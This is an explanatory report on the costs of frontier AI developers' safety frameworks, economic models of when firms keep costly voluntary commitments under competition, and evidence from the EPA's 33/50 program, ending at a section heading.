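# What safety measures cost frontier AI developers, and which voluntary commitments survive competition

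## What developers have promised and what kinds of cost the promises carry

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. California law defines the term by computing power. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

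Since 2023, about a dozen AI companies, including all five of these, have published safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what protections it will add if the tests find them. Some frameworks also include a promise to stop work. The promises in these frameworks began as voluntary, and keeping them takes money, staff and time that a rival may be spending on its next model. It is unclear which promises a company will keep when doing so means losing customers, revenue or its place at the frontier.

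### Who has published a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The twelve were the five companies above and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. A separate METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

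California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law is much narrower than a bill that the governor vetoed the year before, and *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes its approach as "very light-touch". Each developer still defines its own thresholds of danger and chooses most of what it promises, and it can change those choices in the next version of its framework. OpenAI (2026) responded with a second document, which covers its duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice, and kept its older framework for practices that go beyond the law.

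### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. The company promises to add stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability, known as a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI then requires strong security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before any outside release. A model reaches the upper one, "Critical", when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it could, with the right tools and equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a human. OpenAI promises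 that it will then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the case and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. A board committee oversees the decision.

These promises depend on evaluations, which test how close a model is to a threshold. Testing that stops too early can miss dangerous abilities, so seven of the twelve companies also promise to draw out a model's full abilities. Nine state when or how often they will test, typically before release and often also during training and after release.

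The protections fall into two groups, misuse safeguards and weight security. Misuse safeguards stop users of a released model from getting help with serious harm. A company can vet its customers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a classifier guard, which is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Weight security protects the model's stored parameters, or weights, against theft. A company needs both because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the company's guards.

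Many frameworks then state what the developer will do if the protections are not ready. A conditional pause is a promise to stop or delay training or release in that case. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to such a pause, but the company has since narrowed that promise, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Passages collected by METR show that the wording varies a good deal between companies. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment until its protections caught up with the risk, while Amazon promised only to withhold release. xAI said it would release a model that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. METR also counts OpenAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, although OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining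 risk and go ahead.

The remaining parts concern reporting and governance, or who learns about the risks and who answers for the promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one of the more detailed policies, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, showing the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and letting staff report breaches anonymously. One named officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not assess the quality of the results.

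All twelve companies also said they would update their frameworks over time. This is sensible in a young field, but it also lets a company rewrite an expensive promise instead of keeping or breaking it.

### Why each company has a reason to leave caution to others

Firms in other industries made voluntary promises before AI developers did. An article in the magazine Resources on voluntary environmental programs distinguishes those in which a public agency sets the terms, those in which government and industry negotiate them, and those in which firms set their own. AI safety frameworks began as the third kind, self-regulation, like McDonald's decision to replace its foam burger boxes with paper. Firms that joined an early American program on toxic chemicals wanted to stand out from rivals, win good publicity or head off regulation, and some wanted recognition for work they had already begun.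 A firm can get most of those benefits from an undemanding promise.

Demanding promises run into a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all developers took part, but each does better by leaving the effort to the others. If a developer holds back a model for an extra month of testing, it alone pays the testers and forgoes a month of sales. If the testing prevents a disaster, the public benefits, and so do the rivals who kept selling in the meantime.

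Bengio and colleagues give two separate reasons why developers may invest too little in safety. Many of the harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so even a company with no rivals would have too little reason to prevent them. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They also note that countries may face the same trade-off if governments expect others to press ahead without comparable safety measures.

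Anthropic goes further and argues that one company's caution may not make AI any safer. If one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

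That argument suits a company that wants to keep selling, and it is stronger for some dangers than for others. If five companies offer equally capable models, an attacker refused by one can go to another. But a company whose model can do something no other model can does remove the danger by withholding it, at least until a competitor catches up. A company's own precautions also matter against theft, because only the owner can guard the model's weights.

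### Five kinds of cost

How much the collective-action problem affects a company depends on the costs of its safety measures, which can take at least five forms.

One-off engineering is work that a company pays for once. For an AI developer, this might be building an isolated network to hold its model weights.

Running costs recur daily or with each use of a safety measure. A classifier that screens messages uses computing power on each one, and each new model needs its own round of evaluations.

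Safeguards can also annoy customers or drive them away. Suppose a biology teacher preparing a lesson asks a chatbot how a certain toxin affects the nerves. The chatbot refuses, so she tries another company's. This is a false refusal, which happens when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Its cost is hard to see in the accounts because it is lost business from people who did not come back.

Disclosure hurts a company's business when the information that reassures the public also helps its competitors. In its policy, Anthropic promises public reports on risk but reserves the right to redact trade secrets and details of its training methods. It also promises to say where it has redacted information and to try to give a brief reason.

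Delay is the cost of finishing later. If a toymaker holds back a new toy for one more safety test and misses Christmas, the toy is still perfectly good in January, but far fewer people want to buy it.

Most parts of a framework carry more than one of these costs, but one or two usually dominate. The table lists the dominant costs of each part and METR's count of how many of the twelve frameworks contained it in December 2025.

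| Part of the framework | Frameworks that contain it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 12 | Running cost, lost or annoyed customers |
| Accountability (oversight inside and outside the company) | 12 | Disclosure |
| Weight security | 11 | One-off engineering, running cost |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Running cost, some delay |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Delay |
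| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Delay |

Promises to halt are somewhat rarer than promises to add safeguards or oversight, which fits the idea that companies are warier of delay, but this is weak evidence. A promise in a policy places no burden on a company until its condition is met, and Cohere, which has no halting condition of either kind, does not focus solely on catastrophes. The count also predates Anthropic's current policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the Meta policy that METR read.

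### Net cost, competitive stakes and the price of delay

Whether a company will mind paying for a safety measure depends on the net cost, which is what the measure costs minus what it brings in or saves. Securing model weights may be expensive, but the weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and it would pay for much of their protection without any promise. Misuse safeguards annoy some users and reassure others, such as a bank that wants a supplier unlikely to embarrass it. For some measures the net cost may even be negative, in which case the company has promised to do what it would do anyway.

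Companies sometimes make a promise conditional on its cost. In its earlier policy, as METR quotes it, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition allowed the company to do less if the protection cost too much.

Competitive stakes are what a company expects to lose in revenue, capital, staff and influence if it falls behind its rivals. They depend on the company's position in the market, whereas net cost is specific to each measure. The two can vary independently, so a developer in a fierce race may still be able to publish a report at little cost. But if a measure slows the company down, the stakes become part of that measure's cost.

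Delay differs in kind from the other four costs because the loss depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a month's delay loses the developer a month of sales and little more. If rivals are releasing stronger models every few weeks, the developer may lose its lead, along with customers who then build their software around a competitor's model and have little reason to switch back. Those customers' payments would have helped fund the next model, so a short delay can turn into a lasting gap. False refusals also do more harm to a developer when customers can turn to another chatbot, but engineers can adjust a classifier guard to block fewer harmless questions. A company that has promised to wait until a protection is ready can shorten the delay only by finishing the protection sooner or lowering the standard.

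The company also can't know in advance how much keeping the promise will cost. It makes the promise well before its models reach the threshold, and learns how close its rivals are only when it has to keep it. By then it has a powerful new model that it could be selling. Anthropic now deals with this uncertainty through a competitor clause, which makes a protection depend on what rival developers do. When it is clearly ahead, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model for as long as necessary, but only until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

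### The claim to be tested

This suggests that firms will keep promises that are cheap or profitable and drop costly ones, either by breaking them or by rewriting them. A company that kept an expensive promise while its rivals pulled ahead would be evidence against this prediction, as would one that broke a cheap promise for no obvious gain. The six signatories without a framework may be a small example of the second case, since publishing a policy is one of the least expensive things a developer can promise, although it might be more expensive for a company with few safety staff.

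A promise whose condition has never been met provides no evidence either way. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold was in that position until August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Older industries have a longer record. From the environmental case studies in Resources, the editors concluded that voluntary programs are hard to justify where the aim is a major change in behaviour. That fits the prediction, but they compared whole programs and did not sort individual promises by what they cost.

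Evidence on the claim comes from formal economic models of when it makes sense for a firm to keep a costly promise, and from studies of what firms did after making similar promises in environmental programs. The evidence on AI itself includes measured costs of safeguards and evaluations, the companies' finances, successive versions of the frameworks, outside scorecards of compliance, and the pauses and withheld releases of 2026.

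## Economic models of when a company keeps a costly promise

Whether a promise is too costly to keep depends on what a company would lose by breaking it. A company that weighs the two will keep a voluntary promise if

C + L ≤ P

where C is the net cost of the promised measure, L is what the company expects to lose by falling behind, and P is the penalty for breaking the promise.

The savings subtracted in C include the company's own share of the losses from any disaster the measure prevents, but not everyone else's share, which is usually much larger.

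L, the expected competitive loss from a safety measure, depends on how much the company has at stake and how likely the measure is to make it lose its position. If a two-month delay carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $500 million of future business, L is $50 million. L also includes the loss of any lead the company could have taken but didn't, so it can be large even when no rival is making progress.

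P is what the company loses by breaking its word, such as customers, staff, investors' trust or freedom from regulation. The company will weight these losses by the chance that anyone finds out, so a $100 million loss with a one-in-five chance of discovery counts the same as a certain loss of $20 million. The penalty is probably smaller if the company openly rewrites the promise in advance, since it hasn't deceived anyone, and the promise has to pass the test with this lower penalty too.

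### A two-company example

Imagine two AI companies, Aster and Birch, which have each made the same two promises. Breaking either promise costs a company $20 million. (All the numbers are invented.)

The first promise is to screen users' requests for help with weapons. Screening costs $3 million and attracts customers worth $1 million, so its net cost is $2 million. It delays nothing, so L is zero. Each company keeps this promise whatever the other does.

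The second promise is to pause training for ten weeks. A pause costs $15 million in idle staff and equipment. It also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $10 million to each of the two companies, so the net cost to the one that pauses is $5 million. But if only one company pauses, it also loses $40 million of business to the other. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither having promised anything.

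| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Aster pauses | Aster +5, Birch +5 | Aster −45, Birch +30 |
| Aster continues | Aster +30, Birch −45 | Aster −20, Birch −20 |

Both companies would be better off if they both paused. But Aster does $25 million better by continuing, whatever Birch does, because C + L is $45 million and P is $20 million. The same is true for Birch, so neither pauses. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

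Now suppose each company promises to pause only as long as the other does. A head start is worth $4 million a week, and each company can tell within two weeks whether the other has resumed work. If Birch resumes on the first day, it wins $8 million of business before Aster follows and saves the $5 million net cost of pausing. The $13 million total is less than the $20 million penalty, so Birch keeps its promise. If neither can see the other's work until the ten weeks are over, Birch can win the full $40 million, which is more than the penalty, so it doesn't pause. Aster expects this and doesn't pause either.

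Visibility alone would not sustain the pause, because if Aster had promised to pause regardless of what Birch did, Birch could resume openly and still collect its $40 million. A conditional promise can sustain a joint pause, but if each company expects the other to carry on, both will carry on without breaking their word.

### Promises that keep a law away

The example assumed a penalty without explaining where it comes from. In one family of models, the penalty is a new law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes the public time and money. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to campaign. Suppose a law would bring the public $10 million of benefits and a campaign would cost $6 million. If the firms voluntarily deliver $4 million of those benefits, the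 law would add only $6 million, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The firms will do this if it costs them less than the law would.

In this model, firms do just enough to keep the public from pushing for regulation, and they do more when the public can organise easily. In a rough test, Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals.

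One of the economists, Thomas Lyon, gave an example in the magazine Regulation (2003). After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry feared public attacks. Its trade association made every member follow a voluntary program, Responsible Care, which a former president of the association called "the industry's franchise to operate". Each firm had a reason to let the others do the work of preventing a new law, since the law would have applied to every chemical firm. Making the program a condition of membership addressed this problem. In experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less eager for strict laws, most of all when the whole industry had joined.

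A single firm may volunteer for the opposite reason, to bring about a law. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. The promise showed regulators that substitutes were feasible, and two years later governments agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000. DuPont was well ahead of its competitors in making substitutes, and gained the most from the new rule. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards would have a similar reason to promise them first and then ask lawmakers to require them of everyone.

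The forestalling model fits AI less well in one respect, because a company can quickly edit its safety framework once the threat of a law has faded, whereas a filter installed on a chimney stays in place.

### Promises that buy a reputation

Another possible penalty is the loss of reputation. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) treats voluntary environmental programs as clubs. Some customers, lenders and regulators would like to reward clean firms but can't tell which ones are clean. A program helps by letting only its members use its name. The reputation this gives them is a club good, meaning that members can keep outsiders from using it and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others.

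In the model, a firm joins a club if the reputation is worth more than the cost of meeting the club's standards. Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that, once inside, the firm makes a second decision: whether to follow the rules or shirk. Suppose membership is worth $10 million and following the rules costs $4 million. An honest member gains $6 million, while a shirker gains the full $10 million if nobody notices, so honesty pays only if the chance of discovery and expulsion is at least 40%. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" that a club can use against shirkers, all of which cost money: outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions.

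Strict standards make the club's name worth more to each member, but they deter some firms from joining, and a small club is harder to make well known. A club that every firm can join does little to identify the leaders. The sponsor may also quietly weaken the standards once the club is well known, because the club's reputation would outlast the conduct that earned it.

Safety frameworks are weak clubs by these standards. Each developer writes its own rules, and Potoski and Prakash argue that a firm's own declaration is less credible than the rules of a shared program, which one firm can't change alone.

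The promises a club can enforce are also limited, because a member can't lose more reputation than the club gave it. A reputation worth $10 million can be enough to hold a member to a $4 million safeguard, but even with perfect auditing it wouldn't be enough to hold Aster to its pause, for which C + L came to $45 million.

### Races with a single winner

Models of pollution mostly leave L out, because a factory rarely loses its place in the market while it installs a filter. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model around L in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and then causes a disaster with probability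 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, and loses ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which gives

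s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because skill then decides most of the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

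| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its safety to stay in front. In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity and µ are both low, though, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. More teams usually make disaster more likely, but if teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, disaster is less likely with five teams (0.5%) than with two (1.3%), since only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

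In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about a rival can increase risk because each team chooses only once, so a team that learns its rival is strong can respond only by taking more risk. This is consistent with the example of Aster and Birch, where a pause worked only if each could see the other, because they can watch each other's conduct and still respond to it.

### Races in which slowing down can pay

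Later models often spread the race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies must complete a number of steps to win. Safe companies pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones bear the risk of disaster themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-company game of this kind and reports how people played it. Unsafe work earns more than safe work in each round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, two safe companies get 1.0 point each and two unsafe ones get 2.0 each, but when a safe company faces an unsafe one, the safe company gets 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. The first company to finish also wins a prize of 100, but a company that has worked unsafely may lose everything at the end.

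Two companies that stay safe throughout can expect 59 points each. A company that works unsafely against a safe rival gets 121.6 points if it avoids disaster, so staying safe is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company can expect just 5.4 points, and staying safe is better only if the risk is above about 92%. Both companies end up unsafe below the first threshold and safe above the second. Between the two thresholds, each does best by matching the other's choice.

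Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a model where firms don't compete for a single prize. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the progress of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's model is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

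The firms' choices depend on the size of the risk, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a number called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing ahead. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two, either racing or a joint slowdown can last. With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer a joint slowdown, but a leader that slowed down alone until its rival caught up would earn about 1.5% less than if it kept racing.

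In this model, firms are more cautious when the danger to them is greater, when they care more about distant profits, and when safety research moves faster. Faster research means a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it.

Fudenberg and Koh also show how visibility affects a conditional pause. Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released, and the paper assumes that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed delay before release. In the middle range of risk, a joint slowdown then holds only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper boundary, a joint slowdown can hold however long the delay is.

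A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main scenario, the companies race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from the common rule.

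In this model, a promise to spend more on safety also helps less than it seems to. If all three companies raise the share of computing power they devote to safety research from 5% to 25%, they race harder because the danger is lower, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it may lower the risk but does not slow the race.

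Companies may find it hard to arrange a common rule by themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law can deter AI companies from working together on safety, including on joint pauses, even when the fear is unfounded.

The number of companies also matters in these newer models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split into more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

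Cheaper inputs can raise or lower safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can increase safety if extra computing improves safety faster than performance. In its model, subsidising the less careful company is often better than subsidising the more careful one, because the more careful company will give up less safety to keep up with its rival.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

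The least realistic assumption in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is probably that there is a single prize. In practice, several developers sell competing models at once, and customers can switch when a better one comes out. In Gan's model, a lead improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all are level. If arriving early mattered half as much, racing companies would spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. So L depends heavily on how long an early lead lasts, which has to be estimated from market data. Sharing the winnings, the idea behind *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), would also leave the losers better off.

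In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any increase in safety lowers a team's score. That describes a pause fairly well, but not a classifier guard, which engineers can build while others train the next model, or weight security, which protects the company's lead. For these measures L may be close to zero, so we can learn little about them from the race models. Some models, including Fudenberg and Koh's and the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also assume that the company can't change the pace of safety research. A real company could use a pause to speed up that research, which would shorten the pause.

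How much companies fear a disaster strongly affects whether they cut safety. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side in an international race wants only to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This goal leaves out disaster, which helps explain why both sides cut safety to the minimum. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes this picture and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. The objection is a good one, because in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and that stops being true if racing is likely enough to destroy the racer. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about disaster only because it would end their profits, yet they sometimes slow down. If they also cared about harm to the public, a joint slowdown would be easier to sustain. But fear can also make a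 company race if it believes that its rivals are more reckless and will otherwise reach advanced AI first.

The models can't establish how large C, L and P are for a real developer. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then calculated how much an early lead would have to matter for them to do so. In the main scenario, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the common rule requires. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the multiple falls to about 7. In both cases the companies race faster than the common rule allows, and that conclusion is more reliable than either multiple.

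All of these models also assume that someone at the company weighs keeping the promise against breaking it. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations often drift into danger without weighing the choice at all. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen seal erosion on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, and the managers who approved the final launch sincerely believed it was safe. A developer that cuts its tests a little after each uneventful release could drift far from its promise in the same way.

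Companies also pass up measures that would save them money. According to Lyon's article in Regulation, an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at one site by 37%, which saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, and none accepted.

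## Did firms in voluntary environmental programs pollute less than others?

Firms in older industries have been making voluntary promises for decades. To see whether voluntary environmental programs worked, economists usually compare firms that joined with firms that stayed out. In the program they have studied most, which covered toxic chemicals, estimates of how much membership reduced a firm's pollution range from nothing to nearly half. Most other programs seem to have had little effect, and in some of them members did worse than non-members.

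### The selection effect

Firms that join a voluntary environmental program may already differ from those that don't, just as many members of a running club could run further than most people before they joined. This selection effect can make a program look more effective than it is if firms that were about to clean up anyway join to get the credit. It can also hide a real benefit if the program attracts firms that find it unusually hard to cut pollution.

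Members of the toxic chemicals program, known as 33/50, were much larger than other firms and had been inspected more often. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared 165 members with 160 non-members, all manufacturers. The average member had about 34,000 employees, compared with about 5,000 for the average non-member. In the two years before the program began, inspectors visited the average member's sites about 13 times and the average non-member's fewer than three times.

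The simplest remedy is to compare members with non-members of similar size, industry and inspection history. Researchers can also compare each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of constant differences, such as plant location. Neither method accounts for a firm that had already decided, for reasons nobody recorded, to cut its pollution in the year it joined.

To isolate a program's effect, economists look for something that made some firms more likely to join but didn't otherwise affect how much they polluted. Suppose a government drew lots to decide which firms to invite. The invited firms would otherwise resemble the rest, so if their pollution fell faster, the program would be the likely cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran 33/50, invited some firms before others, and several studies use the early invitations in the same way. This works less well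 than a lottery because the EPA started with the biggest polluters, which may have cut their pollution for other reasons, such as pressure from their neighbours.

### The 33/50 program

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they release each year. In 1991 the EPA picked 17 of these chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It asked companies to help cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

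The agency first wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. It eventually invited 10,167 companies. The 1,294 that accepted produced almost 59% of the releases in 1990.

A firm that joined only had to file a plan for reducing its releases. The EPA didn't require a specific target, but more than 82% of members included one in their plans. A member could miss its target or leave the program without penalty. Members received technical advice, a certificate and a mention in the EPA's reports. In the condition C + L ≤ P, the penalty P was close to zero unless customers, neighbours or inspectors treated members differently from other firms.

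The EPA announced that releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. Innes and Sam report that these releases fell by 52% between 1990 and 1996, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 25%.

In *Toxic Substances* (1994), Congress's auditors at the GAO were more cautious about the reduction of 596 million pounds that firms had reported between 1988 and 1992. The EPA counted from 1988, so about 40% of the reduction came before the program existed. Firms that never joined accounted for 26%. Firms also estimated the figures themselves, and neither the EPA nor the states had to verify them. One plant in Virginia reported that its releases of methanol, which the program didn't cover, had fallen from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year, but state officials found that the plant had only changed how it estimated them.

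Even the simple gap between members and non-members depends on which firms a researcher counts. In the table, the first two rows come from Innes and Sam and the last two from Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

| Firms compared | Period | Fall in members' releases | Fall in non-members' releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms that reported releases | 1990–96 | 59.3% | 42.9% |
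| 212 manufacturers (average per firm) | 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% |
| 7,430 companies in the EPA's records | 1991–95 | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 368 publicly traded companies | 1991–95 | 42.4% | 43.6% |

### Why later studies disagree with early ones

*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon 1999), an early study of the American chemical industry from 1991 to 1993, found, after correcting for selection, that membership significantly reduced toxic releases. Innes and Sam put that reduction at just under 19%. Khanna and Damon also found that membership lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. If those expectations were right, joining was profitable in the long run.

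Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed with the earlier study by Madhu Khanna and Damon. They studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and concluded that releases fell between 1991 and 1995 because of a trend independent of the program. Releases were falling among non-members too, and a study that doesn't allow for a general decline will credit the program with part of it. According to Innes and Sam, Madhu Khanna and Damon hadn't allowed for it.

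Firms had other reasons to cut these chemicals. Congress had strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA was writing emission limits for 189 air pollutants. Many firms could expect the new limits to cover chemicals in the program, so they had reason to cut emissions early. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left these two out and found no reduction linked to membership. According to *Resources*, membership led to higher emissions once the two were excluded.

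The two chemicals made up less than 15% of the releases in 1988, so the treaty can't explain most of the overall fall. It could still explain much of the gap between members and non-members if members used more of these chemicals.

The general decline probably doesn't fully explain members' reductions either, because Innes and Sam allowed for it and still found a large effect. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, compared each firm with its own past, and corrected for the kinds of firm that joined. They estimate that membership cut toxicity-weighted releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of the cut came in the first year. Redesigning a factory usually takes longer than that, so many members may have relied on cheap measures or on changes they had already planned. If the changes were already planned, the correction for selection was incomplete and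 the true effect is smaller.

Innes and Sam also found that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. This happened even though the EPA had said it would inspect members and other firms in the same way. Firms that regulators had been watching closely were more likely to join, and fewer inspections may have been a bigger reward for them than a certificate.

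Another source of disagreement is what counts as a member. The EPA recognised a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared plants within member companies. Releases fell by 46% at the 126 plants that had made their own commitment and by 43% at the other 1,908. After the usual corrections, the commitment made no significant difference. This design removes differences between companies, but it would miss the program's effect if a member company told all its plants to cut pollution, because both groups would improve.

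Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on individual plants and found that members did cut releases faster. The effect was smaller when they defined membership by company instead of by plant.

Comparisons can also understate what a program achieves. If members discover a cheaper way to clean metal parts and other firms copy it, or if inspectors use the time they save on members to visit other firms, non-members also pollute less and the gap narrows. EPA officials told GAO that they believed the program had influenced some firms that never joined.

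33/50 probably reduced pollution somewhat, but by much less than the headline figures. The estimates vary too much with the choice of firms and chemicals to give a reliable size for the reduction.

### What members did to cut their pollution

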